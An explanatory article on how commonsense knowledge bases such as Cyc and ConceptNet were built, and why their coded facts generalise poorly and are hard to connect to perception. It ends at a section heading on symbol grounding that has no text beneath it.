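# Why commonsense knowledge bases have struggled to connect to perception and to generalise coded facts

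## What commonsense knowledge bases are and how they were built

A commonsense knowledge base stores everyday knowledge as explicit statements that a computer program can look up or reason with. Nearly all people have this knowledge and seldom state it, for example that a person must be awake to eat, that lemons are sour, and that nobody remembers events that have not happened yet. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to build large commonsense knowledge bases in the 1980s because they believed that programs for reading, planning and giving expert advice failed because they lacked such knowledge. The best known are Cyc, which a specialist staff has written largely by hand since 1984, and ConceptNet, which grew out of sentences that volunteers typed into a website. In *Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (2012) includes in common sense both the knowledge of the world that every schoolchild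 has and the methods for drawing obvious conclusions from it.

Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, ask what happens when someone sticks a pin into a carrot. Any reader knows that the hole is in the carrot, not the pin. A program could give the same answer if someone had stored that fact, but the fact wouldn't help with a skewer and a potato. It would be more useful to store the rule that pushing a sharp, hard object into a softer solid leaves a hole in the softer one. If the program also has the facts that pins are sharp and hard and that carrots are soft and solid, it can apply the rule and conclude that the carrot has a hole. To handle the skewer and the potato, it needs only the same kinds of facts about them.

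Builders of such systems have repeatedly run into two difficulties. The first is that coded facts do not carry over well to situations their writers did not foresee, and the system often fails without warning. Researchers call this weakness brittleness. The rule above misses a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, since a finger is neither sharp nor hard, but a rule loosened to cover the mitten may start to predict a lasting hole in a glass of water. The second difficulty is connecting the facts to perception. Inside the program, "carrot" is a string of characters linked to other strings, and none of those links leads to a patch of orange in a camera image. A robot has to get from pixels and pressure readings to "pin", "hard" and "carrot" before it can apply the rule. Making that connection is called symbol grounding, and it requires something other than more symbols, which are all a knowledge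 base contains.

### Assertions, triples and rules

A single statement in a knowledge base is an assertion, which may be a fact or a rule. Assertions draw on a fixed vocabulary of kinds of things and relations between them, usually with the kinds in a hierarchy (a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal), and this vocabulary is the ontology. The simplest assertion is a triple, which joins two things by one relation. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, write the fact that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail). Many triples together form a network with things as its nodes and relations as its links, hence the name knowledge graph. In a logic like Cyc's, the same fact would come out roughly as follows:

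`∀x ( is-a(x, Dog) ⇒ ∃y ( is-a(y, Tail) ∧ partOf(y, x) ) )`

In words, for any x that is a dog, there is some y that is a tail and is part of x.

A logical rule takes more skill to write than a triple, but it is more precise. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) illustrates this with two sentences about Sweden. Every Swede has a king and every Swede has a mother, but there is one king and there are millions of mothers. Logic marks the difference by the order of "for every" and "there is", which a triple cannot express. In either notation, the statement that dogs have tails, read strictly, rules out a dog that has lost its tail. Cyc's builders therefore treat almost every assertion as a default that holds unless there is a known exception.

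An inference engine is the program that derives new conclusions from the assertions. Lenat and Marcus give the example of deciding whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The engine has six rules of thumb: people love their children; a daughter is one of one's children; a first step is a significant accomplishment; someone who sees an event knows who did what; learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy; and happy people smile. It starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. It derives "people love their daughters" from the first two rules, and uses this with the facts of the case to conclude that this person loves this girl. After about half a dozen more steps it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption. The chain of steps also explains the answer. Because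 each rule is only true by default, the result is a strong argument that the person is smiling, but not a proof.

Logical inference is slow when the logic is rich and there are millions of rules. Most builders of knowledge bases avoid this problem by replacing the rich logic with triples, so a program does little more than follow links. Cyc's builders kept the logic and added special-purpose reasoners, more than 1,100 of them by 2023. One computes every consequence of "is located in" links in advance, so Cyc can check whether Austin is in the Milky Way with a single look-up. The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had run out of time on over a million queries in a row. They switched it off about ten years before Lenat and Marcus's 2023 paper.

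### Writing the knowledge by hand

The idea of instructing a program by stating facts to it goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. He presented "Programs with Common Sense" at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and the proceedings appeared the next year. The paper proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which McCarthy and Minsky describe in a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program was to deduce that he should walk to the car and drive, using statements about where the desk, the house and the car are, and about what walking and driving accomplish. This design appealed because anyone could improve the program's behaviour by adding a sentence, without rewriting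 the program. The Advice Taker remained a proposal, and McCarthy supplied only the few premises his example needed.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started the Cyc project to encode commonsense knowledge. It was based at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industry research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) gave the reasons for the project in *CYC*. AI's commercial success at the time was the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules to one specialist domain, such as the diagnosis of infections. Expert systems were brittle, and each took a great deal of labour to build. People, they observed, cope with the unexpected by falling back on more general knowledge, and when that runs out they reason by analogy with a distant field. A doctor at a loss, for example, may think of the disease as an enemy and try to contain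 it. Both methods require broad knowledge, which no expert system had.

They hoped that breadth would also solve the labour problem. Someone adding a rule to an expert system often copies a similar rule and edits it, which is quicker than starting from nothing. A base of a couple of hundred entries seldom contains anything close enough to copy, but a very large one nearly always would, so each addition should take less work than the last. The program might even do part of the editing by analogy. Given a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, it could propose a medical counterpart with bacteria in place of soldiers.

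The plan was to take ten years. The team would choose about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopaedia, as unlike one another as possible, and encode them along with everything a reader must already know to follow them. They tried this first on the encyclopaedia's short entry on coke, the fuel. They began by recording the stated facts in a frame, a record with named slots for properties such as colour, ingredients and uses. Then they moved each fact up to the most general concept for which it held, so that most of the facts about irrigation, for instance, ended up under "transporting". Finally, they wrote down what the article had left out, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, that fuel gets used up, and that people run an industrial process because what comes out is worth more than what goes in. They were surprised by how much economics and human motivation this involved.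 After the 400 articles, between ten and fifty lightly trained people were to add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying and editing, each at a paragraph a day, which would take some 150 person-years in total.

The plan depended on each new article needing fewer new common-sense frames as the knowledge base grew. In the autumn of 1985 each one still required dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles, since an entry on panthers should need little that the entry on lions had not already required. If the rate stayed high, one possibility they named was that the base might need a quite different organisation, such as links to simulations of the world. Perception was outside the plan from the start, and the milestone of representing one piece of every type of knowledge excluded perceptual knowledge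 such as visual scenes.

The project outlasted its schedule by decades, and its methods changed. Davis and Marcus remark that the aim of encoding the 400 articles seems to have lapsed quietly early on. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reports that frames had proved awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or about what Israel believes the U.S. wanted, and that the team had moved to a fuller logic. The team had also dropped numerical certainties, because dozens of people were inventing figures for hundreds of thousands of rules and nobody could keep the figures consistent. And it had divided the base into contexts, or microtheories, which are sets of assertions that rely on shared assumptions. For example, the rule that one can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts holds in daylight among healthy people, but not in an operating theatre, where hearts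 may be visible, or in total darkness, where noses are not.

Later the staff found new assertions by examining random pieces of text for places where a writer relies on the reader's knowledge. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", "its" refers to the barn. From this an editor gets "horses have heads" and "barns have roofs", and then tries to generalise them. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". "Different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but the editor goes no further because different objects do share owners and countries of origin. With the standard classification of living things already in the base, a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other replaced about a hundred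 million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse". In all these cases a person does the generalising when writing the rule. The program can apply the rule to anything its terms cover, but those terms cover only what the editor thought to include.

### Volunteers, web pages and paid workers

Push Singh, at MIT, thought that ordinary people could write the facts. *Open Mind Commonsense Corpus* (Singh, 2000) announced a website, on 7 September 2000, where anyone could add to a database of everyday knowledge and download its contents free from the start. Contributors typed sentences or completed them ("A knife is used for ..."), and four years later some 14,000 people had supplied more than 700,000 sentences. *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004) describes how extraction rules turned these sentences into a network of 1.6 million assertions, linking 300,000 nodes through twenty types of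 relation.

ConceptNet's nodes are short English phrases such as "buy food" or "drink coffee", so a program can match them directly to ordinary text. To use Cyc on a text, one must first translate the text into Cyc's logic and resolve every ambiguity. ConceptNet was also free, while most of Cyc was not open to the public. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) names Cyc's restricted access as a possible reason for its lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, the company that owns it. ConceptNet was easier to use but less precise. It did not separate the senses of a word, and about 1.25 million of its 1.6 million assertions were generic links recording only that two things were related. The other 350,000 or so gave a definite relation such as cause, purpose or location.

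By version 5.5, in 2016, ConceptNet had over 21 million links, 8 million nodes and 36 core relations. Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, supplied 18.1 million of the links, and many of these are facts about words, such as that "leaves" is a form of "leaf" or that the Czech for "cold" is *studený*. Triples about everyday life, like (car, UsedFor, driving), come largely from Singh's volunteers and online games designed to collect similar facts.

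Other researchers drew on text that was already on the web. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) argues that web authors are volunteers too, who have contributed common sense without intending to. Programs usually extract facts from this text by matching patterns of words. A program that finds "pianists such as Yuja Wang" can record that Wang is a pianist. If her name later appears in a list beside an unfamiliar one, the program can guess that the second person is also a pianist. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), at Carnegie Mellon University, has gathered facts in this general way since January 2010. Davis and Marcus report that five years later it had 89 million candidate facts, with high confidence in about two million.

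Mining of this kind works better for pianists than for ordinary objects such as pins, because few people write down what everybody knows. Two later projects tried to get around this problem. WebChild, which a group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany released in 2014, collected properties of ordinary things, such as their shape, taste or colour. Its second version, in 2017, had about 18 million assertions. Quasimodo, from 2019, draws on the questions people put to search engines and online forums. Someone who asks why cats purr already assumes that they do, so the question contains a fact the person would hardly have bothered to state.

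ATOMIC, also from 2019, was again written by people, this time for pay. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI gave crowdworkers about 24,000 short descriptions of events, such as one person complimenting another. The workers wrote down why the first person might have done it, what that person would need to do beforehand, how the other would feel and what either might do next. This produced some 877,000 if-then statements of nine types, most of them about motives, feelings and consequences, which earlier knowledge bases had covered thinly. A successor in 2020 expanded this to 1.33 million statements and 23 relations, and added statements about physical objects.

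### Size and cost

Cyc turned out to be a far larger task than first estimated. An early estimate, recorded in the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), was 350 person-years and 250,000 rules. By 1995 Lenat was already reporting about a million assertions over some 100,000 concepts, after 100 person-years of work. The Mannheim figures for June 2017 are 21 million axioms and rules, about 1,000 person-years and a total cost of $120 million. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. The last two labour figures are hard to reconcile, since a staff of fifty would add only about 300 person-years in six years, and both are best taken as rough. Even so, Cyc's staff wrote assertions far faster than the early estimate assumed, some 20,000 per person-year against about 700, but the estimate badly understated how many would be needed.

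*How much is a triple?* (Paulheim, 2018) calculates the cost per statement from such totals. Dividing Cyc's $120 million by its 21 million statements gives $5.71 each, while statements that programs extract automatically from existing text cost between about one cent and fifteen cents. The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison favours the extracted statements because the units differ. Cyc's rule about groups of living things counts as one statement, and so does the extracted fact that Yuja Wang is a pianist. Counts for different knowledge bases are also hard to compare, as Liu and Singh warned when Cyc and ConceptNet each had a count of about 1.6 million.

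### Knowledge learned from text

A pretrained language model is a neural network rather than a list of assertions. The network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and its makers train it to predict text. Given a passage with a word missing, at the end or somewhere in the middle, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts each weight slightly to make the missing word more probable, and repeats this for passage after passage, through billions of words. Each word acquires an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents it, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. Early systems such as word2vec (2013) produced only these lists, one per word. Later models recompute the numbers for each sentence, so "pen" is represented differently beside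 "pig" than beside "ink".

Language models acquire commonsense knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. A network whose weights favour "carrot" over "pin" as the thing with the hole will predict many stories slightly better, so training pushes the weights that way although nobody has written the rule. This knowledge is implicit, meaning that the model's answers reflect it but no readable statement corresponds to it. Users can draw it out by giving the model a sentence to complete or a question to answer, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on some thousands of sample questions with their answers. Nobody has to decide how general the rule should be. A skewer and a turnip that never appeared together in the training text have embeddings near those of the pin and the carrot, so the prediction tends to carry over. However, there is no entry to inspect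 or correct, and a right answer does not by itself show whether the model has learned something about sharp objects or only a pattern of wording.

It is possible to combine the two. Speer and colleagues did so by retrofitting, which starts from embeddings learned from text and shifts them to fit a knowledge graph. If q̂ᵢ is the original list of numbers for word i and qᵢ the new one, the procedure looks for the new lists that make this sum as small as possible:

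$$\Psi(Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\alpha_i\lVert q_i-\hat q_i\rVert^2+\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\beta_{ij}\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term, weighted by αᵢ, penalises moving a word far from the position learned from text. The second penalises distance between any two words linked in the graph (E is the set of links), in proportion to the link's weight βᵢⱼ. Two words with a strong link in ConceptNet therefore move closer together, even if they rarely occur in similar sentences. The formula does not include the name of the relation, so a UsedFor link and a PartOf link of equal weight have the same effect.

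## Why written facts are hard to apply to new situations

A written rule is useful in a new situation only if its terms cover the situation and nothing unusual interferes, and the program must also find it among millions of others. Researchers have argued since the 1960s that these conditions are harder to meet than they look. Some of their objections apply only to certain knowledge bases. Objections to writing facts by hand do not apply when programs extract the facts from text, and objections to logic do not apply to ConceptNet's triples. But objections to any finite store of explicit statements apply to every knowledge base.

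Davis and Marcus list five obstacles to automating common sense, and two of them concern work that researchers haven't done. One is that hardly anyone had tried to write a theory of many everyday domains, such as social institutions or the commonsense understanding of living things. Davis's *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (2017) counts time as the only domain where representing the knowledge is close to a solved problem. The other obstacle is that ordinary scenes turn out to be logically intricate. In *The Godfather*, a film producer called Woltz wakes to find his horse's severed head in his bed. The viewer grasps that Hagen, who arranged it, foresaw that Woltz would realise that Hagen had done it to make Woltz realise that Hagen could have him killed. Nobody knew how to represent every part of such a thought in a usable form. More work might remove these two obstacles.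 The other three, which are uncertain conclusions, the choice of how broadly to word a rule, and the great number of rare cases, are harder to attribute to neglect.

### Rules and their exceptions

The rule that birds fly has exceptions, such as penguins, ostriches, new chicks, birds with broken wings and birds in small cages, and it is easy to think of more. Rules about actions have the same trouble. It is often impossible to list every condition an action needs to succeed, which researchers call the qualification problem. McCarthy illustrated it with an old puzzle in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of a 1980 paper. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes walking upstream to a bridge. Someone objects that the puzzle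 mentions no bridge, and the solver answers that it doesn't rule one out. The puzzle doesn't rule out a leak in the boat either. People assume that there is no bridge and that the boat doesn't leak, but neither assumption follows from the puzzle's sentences.

One way to proceed is to gather all the exceptions under a single word:

`∀x ( Bird(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) ⇒ Flies(x) )`

The rule can be written as "any bird that is not abnormal flies." Exceptions then don't make it false, but it is almost useless in ordinary logic. Before a program can conclude that a bird called Tweety flies, it has to prove that Tweety is not abnormal, which means ruling out every item on an endless list of possible exceptions.

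It is tempting to ignore the exceptions because each of them is so rare. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, repeat an answer to this from Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, two long-standing researchers in the field. There are usually so many rare exceptions that one or other of them is reasonably likely to turn up. Suppose a rule has 100 exceptions, each of which applies in 0.5% of cases, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them applies is

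$$(1-0.005)^{100}=0.995^{100}\approx 0.61$$

so there is about a 39% chance that at least one does. An editor who patiently writes in half of the exceptions still leaves 50, and the chance of meeting one of those is about 22%. A plan that relies on five such rules, with none of the exceptions written in, gets through without trouble only about 8% of the time. These inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If each exception applied in 0.01% of cases, the 39% would shrink to about 1%.

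The usual way to handle exceptions is to let the program assume that nothing is abnormal until it has evidence to the contrary. Classical logic does not allow this because it is monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines this to mean that if a set of statements T implies a conclusion B, then T with any further statement added still implies B. That suits mathematics, where a new theorem never overturns an old one. But someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, and withdraws that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. In 1980 three papers, by McDermott and Doyle, by Reiter and by McCarthy, set out non-monotonic logics, which allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way. McCarthy's version, circumscription, keeps the set of abnormal things as small as the known facts allow. If the program knows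 only that Tweety is a bird, the smallest possible set is empty, so it concludes that Tweety flies. If someone adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins cannot fly, the smallest set has to contain Tweety, and the program withdraws the conclusion. Cyc's defaults serve the same purpose, and its microtheories handle exceptions that depend on the context.

Assuming normality fixes the logical problem, but a program that does so will still be wrong whenever an unlisted exception applies. It can withdraw a conclusion only if someone has written down that the new information matters. If a user adds that the feathers of Tweety the bird are soaked in oil, and the knowledge base has no statement connecting oil with flight, the program will still conclude that Tweety flies. Microtheories shift part of the problem to choosing the right context, and Davis and Marcus cite outside users who complained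 that the research edition of Cyc had over 20,000 of them, nested up to 50 levels deep. Delgrande and colleagues still consider how to ensure that such systems draw the right conclusions an open question.

Probabilistic rules don't need a list of exceptions, and by the end of the 1980s they were clearly preferable to non-monotonic logic for many applications. But a rule that 90% of birds fly still gives the wrong answer for a bird covered in oil, unless someone has supplied a figure for oiled birds. The problem of exceptions is therefore only partly due to classical logic. Any finite store of rules has the same problem if its rules are not general enough for a program to work out that oil damages feathers and that a bird with damaged feathers can't fly.

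### What changes and what matters

After any event, a program has to work out which of its facts are still true. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple case with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving it gives it the new position. A red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One could add a rule that moving does not change colour, and another that painting does not change position. However, with M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules about what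 actions do not change.

The remedy is a single default, the common sense law of inertia, by which a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that an action changed it. The law proved hard to state correctly. Hanks and McDermott (1986) tried it on a short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. Any reader concludes that Fred dies. The logics of the time selected for the smallest set of departures from inertia, and the story allows two such sets with one departure each. Either Fred stops being alive when the gun goes off, or the gun stops being loaded during the wait and Fred lives. Nothing in the logics favoured the first outcome. Later formalisms give the right answer, and according to the encyclopedia entry, the technical frame problem is more or less solved.

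This solution still leaves many facts to be written, as a variant that Hayes contributed to Commonsense Reasoning's *Problem Page*, an online collection of test problems, shows. Between the loading and the shot, the gun either lies undisturbed for five minutes, spends five minutes at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, lies on a table in a public place for two years, or goes into a ten-ton stamping mill. The law of inertia implies that the gun is still loaded after both the five undisturbed minutes and the two years, because neither description mentions an event that would unload it. People answer differently in these two cases because they know that a passer-by might have tampered with the gun.

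Philosophers borrowed the name for a wider problem. A robot that stores its picture of the world as sentences might take a cup from a cupboard to make tea. The cup has moved and the teapot has not, but if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot can't re-examine every sentence each time it moves. Most programs update only the facts that an action directly concerns, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, so they would fail to record that the spoon had moved. It would help to check only the relevant facts, but relevance depends on the task. When the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because a program could recognise each context only by features that count as relevant in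 some broader context. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, held that in principle anything could be relevant to anything, and compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

McDermott answered that a program may reasonably stop looking for consequences early, since people miss them too, as any beginner at chess does. Fodor replied that this does not settle when it should stop. Faster look-up does not solve the problem either, because a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone must first think to search for them.

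The problem of picking out relevant facts has little to do with who wrote them, because a program with a hundred million mined triples has to choose among them too. The problem also gets worse as the store grows, which counts against the Cyc founders' plan to cure brittleness through breadth. Dreyfus's regress is the weaker part of the case. It shows only that rules for relevance must stop somewhere, and a rule of thumb that stops in a good place would be enough for most purposes. A pretrained language model has no list of sentences to search, and its learned weights determine which parts of a passage affect the answer. That avoids Fodor's form of the puzzle, although some philosophers argue that a version of it arises for neural networks too.

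### How broadly to word a rule

Whoever writes down the rule that a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not the pin, has to decide how widely it applies. Besides the finger in the mitten and the pin in water, Davis and Marcus ask about nails driven into wood, staples in paper and a spade in the ground, and whether each needs its own rule, a question to which nobody had a general answer in 2015.

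The rule that pushing a sharp, hard object into something makes a hole is difficult to extend to new cases. If an editor drops "sharp" and "hard" so that the rule covers a finger poked through a mitten, it also predicts a hole in a cushion that someone leans on. Requiring the object to go through the surface excludes the cushion, but may also exclude the mitten, because the finger went through an existing gap. A nail makes a hole and also fills it, so whether the program should conclude that the wood has a hole depends on whether the next question is about pulling out the nail or about a draught. Bread dough closes up again, as water does, but more slowly. To get all these cases right, the editor needs to write down which materials give way and which flow back. The short rule then becomes a small theory of materials, with the original rule as one of its consequences.

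In 1978 Hayes's Naive Physics Manifesto called for a formal theory of everything that ordinary people understand about the physical world. Such a theory is the best reply to the problem of scope, because a rule derived from a good theory holds under the conditions the theory specifies. But the rules then depend entirely on the theory and its vocabulary. Davis points out that "in" stands for different relations in "the soup is in the bowl", "there is a crack in the bowl" and "Boise is in Idaho". If a knowledge base uses one relation for all three, a rule that whatever is in a bowl falls out when the bowl tips over will be right about the soup and wrong about the crack. Fodor gives a more extreme example of a badly chosen word. He calls any particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Flicking the switch then changes a property of every particle in the universe, and it is no longer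 obvious that most actions leave most things as they were. That assumption, known as the law of inertia, depends on a sensible vocabulary, which people have to choose.

A program that works from remembered examples instead of rules still has this problem because, as Davis and Marcus point out, someone has to decide which features it should compare. A pin resembles a skewer in shape but a coin in material. The problem is worst for hand-coding, because the editor has to set a rule's scope before seeing the cases. This applies to triples as well as logic, since a triple with the relation HasA also has a scope. Learned embeddings avoid the choice by drawing the features from data, but nobody can read the resulting scope.

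### Rare cases

Language has a few very common phrases and an immense number of rare ones, a pattern known as the long tail, and Davis and Marcus suspect that everyday situations follow it too. "Of the year" is very common in any large collection of English. "Moldy blueberry soda" is easy to understand, but Davis and Marcus found no instance of it through Google in June 2015. Their example of a rare situation is a robot waiter that fetches a glass for a guest and finds a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot should not pour the wine, but very few texts mention this, and the robot will hardly ever need to know it. Davis adds glasses that are broken, dirty or have soap in them.

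If everyday situations consist of a few common cases and an endless variety of rare ones, progress will be quick at first and slow later. The reward may come only near the end, since a robot waiter that handles half of all mishaps is less than half as useful as one that handles them all. Davis and Marcus think this has made such projects unattractive to software developers.

The robot could infer that the glass is unfit without storing that fact, by using more general knowledge: the guest wants to drink the wine, wine in the glass would touch the cockroach, and people refuse to drink what has touched a dead insect. Davis and Marcus accept this, but note that someone would still have to describe the supporting knowledge and build an inference engine powerful enough to use it. The engine would also have to pick out these three facts rather than others about glasses, so the relevance problem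 returns. The cockroach example is a strong objection to collecting specific facts one at a time, whether editors write them or programs mine them from text. Mining may do worse, since programs find little about things that few people write down. The example counts against a store of general rules only if the rare cases do not follow from a manageable number of them, which no argument from first principles can settle.

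These arguments also don't establish a rate of failure. Davis and Marcus call the long tail of common sense a conjecture. The 39% above came from assumed figures, and how often a spoon is in the cup depends on the kitchen. Chess has no unlisted exceptions, and a warehouse may have few enough to write down. Determining whether the difficulties are crippling or a nuisance requires recording how systems failed in use and measuring how much of the necessary knowledge a base contains.

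### Cracking an egg

In September 1997 Davis contributed a problem to the Commonsense Reasoning collection that has become a standard test of how much work a formal theory takes. A cook cracks a raw egg on the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the two halves of the shell apart with the fingers, and lets the contents fall into the bowl with the yolk unbroken. The task is to write a theory that implies this outcome and also gives the right answers when the cook strikes very slowly, when the bowl is upside down, smaller than the egg or made of loose-leaf paper, and when the cook tries it with a hard-boiled egg, a coconut or an M&M. An acceptable solution has to cover a wide range of variants and contain a core that others can reuse. According to the collection's page, Davis thinks very few of its problems can be solved without considerable simplification. The exceptions Davis named are a problem about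 planning a surprise birthday present and half of one about rabbits in a pen.

By 2004 there were three published solutions to the egg-cracking problem, by Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan, all in logics of action and change. Shanahan's *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning* used the event calculus, a logic for stating which events start or end which conditions. He observes that most logic-based research produces new logics and studies their properties, with little effort to write down common sense in them. Three specialists each devoted a paper to this one problem, which gives a rough idea of the work involved, though a theory of cracking and pouring should also help with the next problem.

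Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, blame logic for much of the labour of representing commonsense knowledge. It offers little guidance on which of two representations is better, contradictions are hard to find, and different engineers simplify in incompatible ways. Morgenstern had found it hard to describe in logic how a liquid flows from an egg into a bowl. Johnston and Williams instead simulated the egg as 60 particles joined by 90 links. At each instant their program moves every particle according to momentum and gravity, and breaks any link that stretches too far. Cracks then spread along the shell without any rule about cracks. The same rules for solids also work for a ceramic bowl, and deleting the yolk and white and changing the shell's texture gives a chocolate egg. Their evidence is a picture of a simulated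 shell after a fall onto a table, and they had no standard measure for comparing the simulation with the logical solutions. A simulation also needs a starting position for every particle, whereas a rule can apply to an egg known only to be somewhere in the kitchen.

Handling these variants requires elaboration tolerance, a property that McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, regarded as essential for human-level AI. A notation is elaboration tolerant to the extent that one can conveniently modify a set of facts in it to take account of new phenomena or changed circumstances. *Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance* describes this as accepting changes "without starting all over". McCarthy's test case was again the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in about twenty versions. The neatest way to solve the original is to describe each state by three numbers: the missionaries, the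 cannibals and the boats on the starting bank. The task is then to get from (3, 3, 1) to (0, 0, 0), which takes eleven crossings. Changing the puzzle to four missionaries and four cannibals means changing only two numbers, though the new puzzle has no solution. But if only one of the missionaries can row, or if there is a bridge, the three numbers cannot represent the new fact, and the programmer has to begin again. In English, either change takes one more sentence, and McCarthy's explanation is that natural language tolerates elaboration well when the reader brings human background knowledge to it.

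The egg and river examples are reasons not to design a notation around a known set of questions. Logical notations can avoid this fault but often have not. The labour of writing axioms is a practical objection, and it would weaken if programs could draft them.

### Knowing and using

In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott argued against the logicist project he had once supported, which was to write down what people know in logic first and worry about programs later. Logicists judged such a theory by whether the right conclusions followed from it. McDermott argued that this test makes sense only if much thinking is deduction or close to it, and he had come to believe that it is not. A doctor who infers measles from a rash is not deducing it, since other illnesses also cause rashes. If most of people's conclusions do not follow from what they know, we cannot tell good axioms from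 bad ones without the program that will use them. McDermott did not think non-monotonic logic solved the problem, because it gave the wrong results on the shooting problem and because no procedure can compute in general what follows in it.

The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed McDermott's paper with replies. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning is not deductive. He argued that nearly all the conclusions that follow from a set of beliefs are a waste of time, and that which ones are worth drawing depends on what the reasoner wants. Two agents with the same beliefs might therefore differ in intelligence because their motives differ. But Doyle thought McDermott too pessimistic about writing knowledge down first. He proposed writing down preferences and plans as well as facts, and treating a default as a preference for making an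 assumption, which a program can compute. McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, called Hayes's manifesto a step on the wrong track and conceded that it was not obvious how to set up a general logical framework for everyday physics. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, complained that McDermott had not gone far enough in describing the problems with logic.

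The complaint about the shooting problem no longer carries much weight, because the technical frame problem now has adequate solutions. The rest of the critique is stronger against using logic to do the reasoning than against using it to describe knowledge. Davis distinguishes several things a logical theory may claim to be. The boldest claim is that a program should reason by proving theorems from the theory. The most modest is that the theory sets out what a reasoner has to know, without specifying how the program stores or uses that knowledge. McDermott's point about deduction leaves most of this modest claim intact. The critique does weaken the idea of a general-purpose store of knowledge, written once for every use. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, calls a completely use-independent account of knowledge the logicists' dream, and thinks it distracted them from more basic problems.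 ConceptNet's developers also hoped to serve every use, though they did not rely on logic.

Brachman and Levesque argue in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) that having everyday knowledge is not the same as having common sense, which they define as the ability to use that knowledge effectively in pursuing practical goals. They compare systems like Cyc to "fact calculators". A person supplies the axioms and the question, presses a button and reads the result, while the goals and history that make the question worth asking remain in that person's head. Their example is Cyc's inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*, and they make the same criticism of work that extends knowledge bases with neural networks. They are therefore not objecting to hand-coding or logic. They expect the knowledge in Cyc to be valuable, but hold that no amount of it will be enough without some account of when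 a system should use it.

They suggest that much of a day is routine, like brushing one's teeth or driving to work, and that people use common sense when something out of the ordinary interrupts. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment for it. They also describe a research programme, not a working system, so it is hard to say how much their missing ingredient would add. Their suggestion does change the robot waiter example, because before the robot can use any rule about insects, it has to notice, while reaching for the bottle, that something is odd about this glass.

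## Why symbols are hard to connect to perception

A robot waiter with a rule about dead insects in drinks would still need to detect the cockroach in the glass. Its camera produces a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, while its knowledge base holds symbols like "cockroach" and "glass". Two claims about this gap are easy to confuse. The philosophical claim is that symbols with no connection to the world mean nothing to the program that handles them, however good its answers are. The engineering claim is that a program cannot reliably derive the right assertion from pixels. Either could be true without the other. A supermarket scanner converts a barcode into the symbol for a tin of tomatoes almost without error, but nobody thinks it understands tomatoes. Someone blind from birth understands the word "cup" but cannot pick out a cup in a photograph.

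### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

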